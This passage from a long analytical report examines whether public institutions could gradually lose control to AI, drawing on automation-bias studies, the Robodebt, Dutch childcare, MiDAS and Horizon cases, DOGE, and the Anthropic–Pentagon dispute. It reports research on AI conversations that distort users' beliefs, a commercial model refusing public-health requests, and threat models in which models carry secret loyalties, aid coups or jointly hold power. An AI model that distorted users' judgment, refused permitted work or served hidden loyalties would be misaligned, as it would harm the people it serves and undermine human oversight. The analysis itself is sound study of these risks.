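The Polish researchers didn't assign doctors to use AI at random, so their result could have other causes, such as a change in the kind of patients who came or the time of year. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right if the loss disappears once doctors stop using the software. Their study is too small to exclude a modest lasting loss. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was gone could plausibly have been from 24% lower to 12% higher than before. The Polish estimate was a 31% fall in the odds, so a permanent loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway, though the two studies counted different things.

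The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before using AI and 39.5% while using it. After they stopped using it, the rate was 36.3%, which wasn't significantly higher than before they started. The software helped them while they used it, but there is no clear sign that it made them better at finding polyps on their own.

Neither study closely matches the situation in the benefits office in year ten. The doctors in both studies kept examining patients themselves, with AI pointing things out, whereas the office's staff had stopped deciding claims. A skill that recovers after a few months of assisted work might not recover after several years without practice, and new employees who never learned to decide claims would have no such skill to recover.

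### When people ask AI what to do

In private life, some people hand over their judgment to AI without being asked to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week in December 2025. The researchers, whose leads included Anthropic staff, used a language model to look for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgment, or lead them to act against their own values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because they could seldom tell from a transcript what the person did next.

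Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a person had actually adopted a false belief or acted on one appeared in 0.048%, and signs that someone had acted in a way that didn't reflect their values appeared in 0.018%. Some people sent messages the AI had written for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

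Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health or society, and under 1% of those about software. Such cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed.

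Users also rated conversations with disempowerment potential more positively than average. Ratings turned negative when people showed regret, but people who had adopted a false belief still mostly gave positive ratings. An office that judged its AI by whether staff liked using it could therefore miss cases where they had stopped thinking for themselves.

The study can't establish how often this happens in institutions because it covers one company's consumer product. It also looks at each conversation separately, so it would miss an official who relied slightly more on AI every month. An official also has colleagues, rules and perhaps an appeals court, which might catch a bad decision or only make her feel safer approving it. Sharma and colleagues don't count losing a skill as disempowerment if people can still see their situation accurately and act on their values. Their example is someone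 who can't navigate by the stars but has GPS. By that definition, a caseworker who can no longer decide a claim without software might not count as disempowered, although her office would have lost effective control.

### Homeland Security's surveillance towers

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has used human review as a reason to apply fewer safeguards to some of its AI. An agency that labels a system "high-impact" must take steps such as assessing the system's effects, training the staff who use it and letting people appeal, unless its chief AI officer waives a requirement. The label depends on whether the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (2026), Froude, an analyst at the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward, reports that DHS declined to give several tools this label because its staff don't rely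 fully on their output.

One of these tools is a surveillance tower made by the defence company Anduril. It scans the border, detects whether something in view is likely to be a person, and alerts border agents. DHS explained that the AI "merely alerts" agents to something it has learned to spot. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where armed officers go. The alerts therefore also determine whom the officers meet, even if the officers decide whom to arrest.

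The two sides are looking at different decisions. DHS has a reasonable case about arrests, because an agent can see the person and ask questions before doing anything. But the decision about where to send agents rests almost entirely on the alert. An agent who follows up an alert can discover that it was a cow, but reviewing alerts can't reveal a person the tower did not flag.

Froude's broader argument is weaker. She calls independent review of an AI's output a myth because reviewers can't unsee that output. The West Point cadets mostly kept their own answers after seeing wrong advice. But they had given those answers before the advice arrived, and a border agent who learns about someone only through an alert has no earlier view to keep.

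### When review works

Reviewers need enough time for the task. Ten seconds was enough for the cadets to compare three features of an aircraft, but the four and a half minutes that caseworkers had in year seven was too little to read a disability file. When time runs short, some reviews may suffer more than others. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month but roughly doubled the number approved without comment.

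Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the system they are reviewing. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of the developers it surveyed used AI to understand a proposed change or to guide their review of it. If the AI's explanation leaves out a problem in the code, the developer may miss it and approve the change. But AI can also help people find the evidence. One developer used an AI comment to find the relevant lines of code, then read them and reached an independent conclusion. A caseworker could do the same with a summary that linked each statement to a page in the claimant's file, provided she sometimes also read pages it didn't link to.

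Skilled reviewers are useful only if the difficult cases reach them. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, found that most changes made by people working with AI were closed without explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code they were changing got their AI-assisted work approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. For work done without AI, the pattern was reversed. The AI-assisted changes may have been simpler, but if not, these projects gave less scrutiny to the contributors who probably knew the code less well.

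Reviewers must also be free to disagree with the AI, which depends mostly on their managers. Kahn and colleagues point out that soldiers could follow bad advice even without automation bias if their standing orders told them to trust the AI more than its accuracy justified. A rule that makes staff write a page to reject a recommendation, but lets them accept it with one click, has a similar effect. An office could require a short reason for both, or have reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's. Having reviewers decide every case first would use up most of the time the AI saved, so a busy office would probably do it only for a random sample and for the decisions that could do the most harm.

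## Have failed automated systems been found out and reversed?

In the AI Establishment scenario, people lose control of decisions quietly and can't get it back. Past failures of government software offer a partial test. Four of the best documented are Australia's Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Michigan's MiDAS unemployment system and Britain's Post Office Horizon.

None of these systems was modern AI. Robodebt did simple arithmetic, the Dutch tax authority used a statistical risk score, MiDAS applied fixed rules, and Horizon was accounting software. These cases are better evidence of how institutions treat a computer's output than of what AI can do.

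### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system called Robodebt to decide whether people had received too much social security. The system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly across the fortnights it covered, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. The government then claimed a debt from anyone who couldn't explain a difference.

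Suppose a woman earns nothing for six months while on benefits, then works for the next six months at A$2,000 a fortnight. She has reported everything correctly and owes nothing. But averaging spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights of the year, so she seems to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight she was on benefits.

Under Robodebt, the Australian government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. It collected A$751 million of that. Both totals are from the federal judge Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

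The first objections came from inside the government before the scheme began. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), a government lawyer advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. That year, officials also compared averaged debts with debts calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and stated that officials would assess income the same way as before. The Royal Commission found that the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, had seen the legal warning a few weeks earlier and chose not to ask why the warning had disappeared.

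People who appealed often won, but the scheme continued. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that a tribunal rejected averaged debts in 431 cases and accepted them in 114. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled five times in 2017 that averaging was unlawful. An appeal by the department would have made his rulings public, but the department didn't appeal and kept using the method on everyone else.

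In January 2017 a long-serving employee told a journalist about the errors. She alleged that staff couldn't check the system's results against evidence people had already sent in, according to extracts from the Royal Commission's report in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The minister then in charge dictated a reply in less than 15 minutes, and it didn't address the incorrect debts. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry that year. But Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman (*Operation Myrtleford executive summary*).

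The problems were public by then, but most of the harm came later. Judging by figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), about four-fifths of the scheme's 1.15 million reviews took place from early 2017 onward.

According to Carney (2020), a single test case led the government to abandon the scheme, the morning after it conceded that it couldn't defend the debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato.

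The government refunded the money and agreed to pay another A$112 million. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court judge who approved that settlement saw little evidence that officials had known Robodebt was unlawful. But the opposition promised a Royal Commission and won the 2022 election. The commission released thousands of documents, which supported a claim that officials had known or hadn't cared. In 2026 Justice Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million. The election came too late to stop Robodebt, but it led to the public learning more about the scheme and victims receiving more money.

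### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 until about 2020, the Netherlands used a model to give applications for childcare benefits a risk score, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. The model treated lacking Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and the staff couldn't see why an application had scored highly. Officials then stopped payments to many families, or demanded back a whole year's benefits because of a missing signature or a small unpaid bill. An early official estimate put the number of parents harmed at about 26,000, and the government later recognised many more.

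The score did only part of the damage. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, blames all three branches of government. Parliament passed laws that treated small mistakes as fraud. The agencies had a financial reason to look for more fraud, because the money they recovered helped justify the cost of their investigations. Administrative courts knew the policy was hurting families and didn't protect them.

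A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, began challenging the decisions in 2014, but judges accepted the tax authority's strict reading of the law. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017. Reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws then uncovered internal documents, and a few members of parliament kept asking about them. In October 2019 the country's highest administrative court dropped the strict reading, and in January 2021 the cabinet resigned.

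On the day of the first Robodebt settlement, the Australian opposition politician Bill Shorten compared his country unfavourably with the Netherlands, noting that no Australian minister had been sacked or demoted over the scheme (Shorten 2021). The Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, had resigned, but he remained in the job after his party won the election two months later. The Dutch inquiry warned in 2024 that the underlying causes were still there and that the scandal "could happen again tomorrow".

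### MiDAS

Michigan went further and let software called MiDAS decide who had committed fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS compared what unemployed people had reported with their employers' records. If the two didn't match, it sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If they didn't reply, it could find them guilty of fraud and impose a penalty of four times the disputed amount, plus interest.

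Claimants and legal aid lawyers objected from the start, but many people learned they had been accused only after the deadline to appeal had passed. Some found out when the state seized their tax refund. In April 2015 a group of claimants and a trade union sued in federal court. Local journalists covered the story, and that August the agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases on its own. State auditors criticised the system the following year.

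The agency later reviewed its decisions from this period:

| Who decided | Fraud findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

That makes about 44,000 false accusations. The cases that reached staff may have been different to begin with, so the gap doesn't measure how much the staff helped. But the staff still got nearly half of their cases wrong, a much worse record than most reviewers had in the experiments on bad advice.

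The agency kept using MiDAS for other work but had people make fraud decisions again, moving those decisions down from the fifth degree of delegation, where software decides alone. In 2022 Michigan's supreme court allowed victims to seek damages from the state, which settled for $20 million.

### Horizon

Horizon recorded sales and cash at British post offices, many of them run by self-employed subpostmasters. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. Thousands more paid for shortfalls that may never have existed.

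The software only supplied information, which is the lowest degree of delegation. It did so much harm because courts treated its records as proof. English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and the supplier, Fujitsu, held that evidence.

Alan Bates, a subpostmaster in Wales, disputed Horizon's figures from 2000, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003. The magazine Computer Weekly published several subpostmasters' stories in 2009. The chair of the public inquiry has since concluded that Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors, as Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* reports.

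Bates and 554 others sued, and in December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The appeal courts then began to overturn convictions one at a time. After a television drama about Bates caused a public outcry in January 2024, Parliament passed a law that cancelled hundreds of convictions at once. The Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* puts the compensation at over £1.2 billion for 9,100 people.

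### How long reversal took

| System | Period of harm | First objection | What ended or corrected it | Time from objection to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | 2013 to 2015 | Claimants and legal aid lawyers, by 2014 | Lawsuit and press coverage, then an audit and a review | About 1 year |
| Robodebt | 2015 to 2019 | Government lawyer, 2014 | Test case, then an election and a Royal Commission | About 5 years |
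| Dutch childcare benefits | Risk model from 2013 to about 2020 | Parents' lawyer, 2014 | Journalists and MPs, a change of course by the courts, then the cabinet's resignation | 5 to 7 years |
| Horizon | Prosecutions from 1999 to 2015 | Subpostmaster, 2000 | Group lawsuit, then an act of Parliament | 19 years |

In each country, ordinary people had to prove the computer wrong. Robodebt's victims had to find payslips up to five years old, which nobody had warned them to keep. Officials defended the results, and the institutions that should have corrected the errors mostly deferred to the officials. A government that adopts AI could easily repeat this, so the cases support the part of the scenario in which harm continues for years while people are formally in charge.

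These cases are much weaker evidence that anyone lost effective control. Australian ministers could have stopped Robodebt at any time in its four years, and they stopped it overnight when they expected to lose in court. Until then, they and the officials who misled others on the scheme's behalf wanted the savings. Whether ministers were unwilling or unable to stop the scheme made no difference to someone with a false debt, but it matters for the remedy, because a court order that works on unwilling officials may not work on officials who have lost the ability to stop a system.

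Robodebt was also easier to stop because it collected money. Switching it off cost the government some revenue and left claimants better off immediately. Horizon is the closest of the four cases to lock-in. Courts and Parliament could cancel the convictions, but they couldn't supply another system to the thousands of branches that needed one to sell stamps and pay out cash. The Post Office was still using a later version of Horizon in 2025, nearly six years after the High Court ruling, because its attempts to replace it had failed.

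All four failures were also discovered, and undiscovered failures don't lead to inquiries. The cases therefore show that institutions can reverse a bad system, but not how often they do. Niu's comparison of publicly recorded AI failures has the same problem, because it also leaves out failures that never came to light.

### Recent withdrawals

Governments still withdraw automated systems, mostly small ones. In January 2025 the Guardian reported that Britain's welfare department had dropped at least six AI prototypes, including one meant to speed up disability payments. Officials had found it hard to make them reliable enough for wider use. Since the department was still testing them, it could drop them without disrupting anyone's benefits.

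Australia has paused part of an automated welfare system already in use, though it was conventional software, not AI. A 2022 change in the law required officials to consider jobseekers' circumstances before cancelling their payments, but nobody built that step into the system. In August 2025 the Ombudsman found that 964 people had lost their payments unlawfully before officials paused the cancellations in July 2024. Far fewer people were harmed than under Robodebt, and officials stopped the error in about half the time. It still lasted more than two years, even though Australia had just held a Royal Commission into Robodebt.

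Neither example tests what would happen if a government tried to withdraw an AI system that made a service's everyday decisions.

### What could make correction fail

Robodebt's victims received letters demanding thousands of dollars, which gave them a reason to fight. If an AI system instead underpaid 400,000 people by £3 a week, they would lose about £62 million a year in total but only £156 each, and few would spend days on an appeal even if they noticed.

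A language model's mistakes might also have nothing in common. It might misread one claimant's medical letter and overlook another's rent increase. Lawyers would find it hard to combine those cases, and winning one might not help the next claimant. One ruling could end Robodebt because every debt calculated by averaging income had the same flaw, which a judge could understand from a single example.

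Returning to human review was also fairly easy in Australia. Before Robodebt, officers had reviewed about 20,000 suspicious files for each year by hand, and the Royal Commission thought those reviews had probably found most of the real overpayments. Robodebt's online system also worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers, so it never ran without staff. In the scenario, by contrast, the benefits office in year ten has almost nobody left who can do the work by hand.

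Courts could also fail to correct an automated system. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites research by Calo and Citron on automated agencies that leave too little of a record for judges to review. In the Horizon cases, the courts' main evidence against subpostmasters came from the system the subpostmasters were disputing. Judges and reporters who relied on the same AI model as the agency might miss the same errors the agency did.

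But AI could also make a failure like Robodebt much easier to find. A reporter in 2017 with a language model and the tribunal's 431 rulings could probably have spotted the pattern in an afternoon. Getting the rulings would have been the obstacle, because the tribunal didn't publish them.

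## Would AI systems, their makers or political leaders hold the power?

Australian ministers could have stopped Robodebt at any time, so humans held the power throughout. The benefits office in year ten is harder to judge. Its director has lost effective control, but someone else may have gained it. The minister might get her way more easily now that she doesn't have sixty caseworkers to persuade, or the supplier might be able to alter every decision with one update. Or perhaps nobody can control the system.

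These possibilities look the same until somebody wants a change, because ordinarily everyone wants the claimants to get their money.

| Who holds the power | The minister and the supplier disagree | The minister and the supplier want the same change |
|---|---|---|
| Political leaders | The minister gets her way and can confirm it | They get it |
| The company that makes the AI | The supplier gets its way | They get it |
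| The AI systems | Neither can be sure of getting its way | They don't get it, or can't tell whether they did |

Only the last row describes an AI Establishment in the strict sense. In the other two, people rule through AI, though this may not leave the claimants any better off.

### Officials who delay, leak or refuse

Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians can't fully observe what they think or do. An official can work slowly on an order she thinks is wrong, tell a journalist about it or refuse to carry it out. But governments now collect more data about their staff, and AI can combine records that used to be kept in separate systems. Nagawa warns that illiberal leaders can use AI to find and punish officials they consider disloyal, and wants stronger legal protection for officials.

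In their work on the principal-agent problem, Aghion and Tirole treat the boss's ignorance as a disadvantage to her. If she means harm, her ignorance can protect everyone else, but it doesn't always. Frederick the Great's officials used their freedom to keep serfdom, and a senior Australian official used similar freedom to mislead the Ombudsman about Robodebt.

Leaders can also replace officials instead of watching them. Suppose all sixty caseworkers in the benefits office learn of an unlawful order, and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it. The chance that at least one leaks it is about 70%. With only six caseworkers, it falls to 11%. Surveillance that cut the chance for each of the original sixty to 0.2% would have almost the same effect. The 2% is invented, but the example shows that a large staff can be a strong check even if each member is unlikely to leak.

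### DOGE

The Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk unofficially led in early 2025, cut the federal workforce and promised to automate much of its work. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell traces the project partly to a belief that officials should answer mainly to the people at the top. On that view, AI solves the problem of slow or resistant officials. Farrell contrasts this with reformers who want to give officials more trust and the freedom to respond to the public. Both groups talk about efficiency and could use some of the same software. Farrell doesn't think speculation about AI was the only cause of DOGE, or that everyone involved believed it.

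Salvaggio (2025), in *Anatomy of an AI Coup*, called DOGE's work a coup that was happening "cubicle by cubicle". He argued that the AI only had to seem a plausible replacement for staff until they were gone, even if it governed badly. Political leaders could then redirect an agency by rewriting the chatbot's standing instructions. That would put them in control at first, but he expected the systems to fail, which would give more power to the AI companies that knew how to repair them.

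DOGE's record supports only part of this. *AI in Government* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) reports that by September 2025 DOGE had saved little money and had few successful examples of automation. DOGE did cut staff, but AI mostly had not taken over their work. That fits Salvaggio's claim that AI served as an excuse, but it is poor evidence that leaders had found an obedient replacement for officials.

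DOGE's most ambitious tool was meant to help eliminate about half of a catalogue of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Schneier and Sanders think people with a partisan aim were directing it, and they note that Ireland has used human reviewers to clear out old laws. The leaders chose the goal, but the software could still have real influence over which 100,000 rules were eliminated. A lawyer who spent an hour checking each one would need about 48 working years. That is a lot of work for one office, but the US government could pay for it, so leaving the list unchecked would be somebody's decision.

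The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a think tank that favours limited government, sees a danger in any administration that has such tools. Its *Misalignment by design* says the greatest danger may be "government becoming more powerful through AI", because AI makes it cheap to monitor and classify millions of people. Robodebt, which reviewed far more people than officers had checked by hand, is an example. CEI concludes that governments should mostly leave commercial AI alone and that the same abilities can be liberating in private hands. The case for leaving commercial AI alone is less convincing where the state buys its AI from private companies, since limits on what those companies may sell would also limit the state.

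### Rules that a later government inherits

A government can also benefit from systems that its predecessors built with good intentions. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, starts from the fact that agencies can't defend a decision just by citing a language model's answer. They have to check the model's proposals against fixed criteria and keep records, so that each proposed action either passes review or is flagged. Many actions are neither clearly lawful nor clearly unlawful, and in practice the criteria determine which of those go ahead.

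Peterson imagines a new government that wants to turn a regulator against its opponents. In an ordinary agency, the government would have to persuade many officers to interpret the rules selectively and give consistent reasons, and any of those officers might leak. If a language model reviews the cases, loyal staff can submit a case, see why it failed and rewrite it until it passes, so every file would look lawful.

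In Peterson's mathematical model, better records and more uniform criteria at first make abuse harder because they expose blatant violations. After they deter those violations, further reforms of the same kind can make abuse easier, because dishonest insiders learn exactly where the limits are. Peterson doesn't want governments to give up audits or common standards. The argument is theoretical, but it matters here because an office would use the same records and criteria to keep control of its AI. If the office also recorded failed attempts, it could at least see that a case had passed on the thirtieth try.

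### Coups, and power that concentrates without one

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson and colleagues describe how a small group could use advanced AI to seize a state. A president might replace soldiers with robots trained to obey both the law and the president, without anyone deciding which takes priority. The head of an AI company might secretly make its systems loyal to himself and have them build the same loyalty into later systems, some of which might eventually control weapons. A few people might keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup or hack military systems.

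Obedient or secretly loyal systems would be little help in a coup unless governments and armies had already adopted AI, so ordinary adoption could make a coup easier even if nobody was planning one at the time. Unlike the AI Establishment scenario, all these routes also depend on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy.

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report, has since argued that power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi, she described an America that still held elections. Parties would use AI from large technology companies to pick candidates, and the AI would favour those who approved of the companies. Most voters would have no job, so they would choose whoever offered the most generous payments. A small group would decide foreign policy and investment, and voters might not object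 because they were getting richer.

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a more detailed story. A fictional company called Apex supplies the AI for a council that oversees American AI development. The president wants to block a merger between Apex and another company, but the idea is quietly dropped after the council's economic models predict disaster. By 2035, AI that the two companies control drafts most of the council's proposals, evaluates the options and filters what members see.

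The methods in this story are the ones the Tang messengers and the Ming secretaries used, but here human executives direct them. A council member who saw only the drafts couldn't tell this apart from an AI Establishment. To tell the difference, she would have to find out whether the executives could change the advice when they wanted to.

Hadshar's forecast depends on AI eventually doing most human work. She told Qureshi that she wouldn't be very worried about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving at its 2025 level, because companies' influence would then stay within the historical range. She also accepts that nearly everyone would lose from extreme concentration, including many people who are powerful now, so she has to explain why they wouldn't prevent it. Part of her answer is that they may not understand what is happening if they rely on biased AI to follow events.

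### What a supplier can change

A government can write its own AI software and still depend on a company for the model inside it. The British government built a tool called Consult to sort responses to public consultations, but it runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, as Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* (2026) points out. If a supplier changes a model that many departments use, the work of all of them may change at once. To change how thousands of officials work, a minister would have to write new guidance and rely on them to follow it.

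In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic and its partners then adapted the model for the agency, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A choice the company had made for all its customers had hindered public health work. Staff could report the problem because a refusal is obvious, but they would find it much harder to notice if an update made the model summarize some studies a little less favourably.

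The supplier's power depends on how it delivers the model. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can usually replace it or monitor its use. A government with its own fixed copy is better protected. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, or alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon was already using. To change anything, Anthropic had to train a new version, which the Pentagon would test before accepting.

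Governments also put pressure on suppliers. In January 2025 President Trump issued an order, quoted by Salvaggio, calling for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". An order that July against "woke AI" required federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. It gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideology, so the government helped define neutrality for the models it bought. A company that changed its main model to comply would change the answers every customer received from it. Leaders could then influence advice in many offices, both inside and outside government, without giving officials any orders.

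### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 is the best test so far of who prevails when a government and its AI supplier disagree. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened that if Anthropic didn't agree, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

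Two courts then reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, the district court in California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still in progress in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

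Anthropic said it had no "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court answered that the company still shaped Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the military couldn't rely on models "trapped in amber". Both points can be right, because a fixed copy of a model protects a government from sudden interference but soon falls behind, and the government then needs the supplier again. The majority also held that the company's motives didn't matter. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

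Neither side got the other to do what it wanted, but the government showed that it could stop using Anthropic's models. The General Services Administration suspended them on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury removed them within about a week. The Pentagon took longer. It had planned to finish by the end of August but ran about two months late because Claude was part of several systems, including one that sorts and analyses intelligence. This account comes from *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (Jeong, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's reporting. The two-month delay is a mild sign of embedding and far from lock-in.

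The break was also incomplete. In April, the government was discussing how to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, while fighting the company in court. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that by June, agencies were asking for the model and waiting for the White House to say whether they could have it. A company can keep some influence over a government that distrusts it if its product is good enough. It would have much less influence if several rivals had products of similar quality, and the Pentagon replaced Claude with models from OpenAI, Google and others.

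It is hard to limit the power of either AI companies or governments without adding to the other's. Hadshar's example is inspecting AI for secret loyalties, which could stop a company from staging a coup. The same inspections would find a hidden switch that a well-meaning company had installed in case a government used the company's AI to seize power. The Pentagon feared such a switch. Whether it would be a safeguard or sabotage depends on which side is abusing its power, and each would accuse the other.

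### Copies of one model in many offices

AI systems could hold power without wanting it. This would happen if claimants' payments depended on how a model interpreted their letters, and no minister, official or supplier could predict or correct the result.

Copies of one model could make such a problem much larger. Suppose a benefits office, its appeals staff and a tribunal each misread 5% of medical letters. If their mistakes are independent, all three will misread the same letter in only one case in 8,000. If they use copies of one model that always make the same mistakes, all three will misread one letter in 20, and appealing won't help those claimants. The real figure would probably be in between, because each office gives its copy different instructions and documents. Offices could measure it by running the same sample of cases through all their systems and counting the shared errors.

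Copies of a model might also respond to an order in the same way without communicating, because their training was the same. Human officials who wanted to obstruct a minister would have to organize, and one of them might give the plan away. Davidson and colleagues point out that an entire AI workforce could come from a few compromised systems, which is one reason they want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers.

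This changes the calculation about leaks. If copies of one model replaced the sixty caseworkers, and the model had a 2% chance of refusing the unlawful order or reporting it, the chance of any resistance would be about 2%, not 70%. But a model that reliably refused unlawful orders would refuse in every office, and leaders couldn't pressure it by threatening to fire it. AI could therefore be a stronger check on leaders than officials are, or no check at all, depending on how its makers train it and what governments let them sell.

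For AI systems to hold the power, more would also have to go wrong than in the other outcomes. Leaders and suppliers, as well as officials, would have to lose control and be unable to fix the problem by switching to another model. To use their position deliberately, the systems would also need aims of their own that lasted from one version to the next. How far today's models have such aims is a question about alignment.

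The Pentagon's departure from Claude is evidence against this outcome, since it could change supplier within months. But changing supplier doesn't make the software easier to understand. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the appeals court's hearing in May. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other such model. It had chosen suppliers it trusted more, but it still couldn't see why their models gave the answers they did. If all the available models shared a flaw, changing suppliers wouldn't remove it.

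## Would institutions and the public slow or stop the process?

Skeptics of the gradual takeover scenario think those who find it plausible underestimate how institutions and the public could resist. Switching AI suppliers is a mild form of resistance. Officials could also refuse to hand over their work, voters could ban the technology, and soldiers and judges might never take orders from software.

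### Officials do more than carry out orders

Some enthusiasts expect AI to fix an old problem in bureaucracies, where orders change as they are passed down. Dean Ball, who later became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI action plan, wrote in 2025 that managers would soon say "jump" and thousands or millions of AI agents would answer "how high?" Bullock and colleagues described a single AI system that could do every task in a bureaucracy. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi argue that no plausible descendant of today's AI could replace a bureaucracy in this way.

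They start from the work of officials, who carry out orders but also have to choose between aims that nobody can measure on one scale. The Work Projects Administration, a US jobs agency of the 1930s, had to weigh stimulating the economy against helping unemployed people immediately. A computer can find the best option only after somebody has decided how much of one aim is worth giving up for the other. That is a political decision, and more computing power doesn't settle it. A language model will suggest a balance if asked, but there is no agreed way to score its answer, so its developers have no general method for improving the next one.

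Officials at every level also reinterpret the aims as they learn what is practical, and adjust to what other offices are doing. Farrell and Shalizi follow the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought that orders from the top might account for only a small part of the coordination in a government. This looseness can be useful, since a local official may know something that the centre doesn't. In Maoist China, the central government took crops based on provincial statistics that exaggerated the harvests, and more than 30 million people starved.

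Statistical models also have difficulty with rare cases, because developers train them to do well on average and accept worse results in unusual situations. A caseworker who meets a strange case can use it to work out what a policy is for, whereas a model may apply the nearest familiar pattern with high confidence and no warning that the case is odd. For example, language models are good at sorting thousands of public comments into themes but weak at noticing the one comment that raises a problem nobody had thought of.

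This is a good argument against a government with no people in it. But Farrell and Shalizi accept that AI might completely automate some bureaucratic processes, and the AI Establishment scenario needs only enough of those in enough places. Nor does AI have to be good at rare cases for an office to adopt it. Suppose 12 of the benefits office's 600 daily claims are unusual, and use these invented accuracy figures:

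| | Ordinary claims decided correctly | Unusual claims decided correctly | Total errors a day | Errors on unusual claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 92% | 80% | about 49 | 2.4 |
| AI system | 97% | 50% | about 24 | 6 |

The system makes half as many mistakes overall, so a director who looked at the total would adopt it. The people with unusual claims would be much worse off, but there would be too few of them to change the average.

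Trade-offs have the same problem. The office has to decide how much medical evidence to require, and a stricter standard stops some false claims but also turns away some honest ones. If no one can score how a model weighs these errors, it is hard to train the model to do better, but equally hard for a minister to prove that the model is wrong.

Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using language models will be harder to control than either enthusiasts hope or critics fear. That would be bad news for a leader who wants perfectly obedient software, but it would offer little reassurance about the AI Establishment, because the scenario includes ministers who can't control their departments.

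### People might fight back

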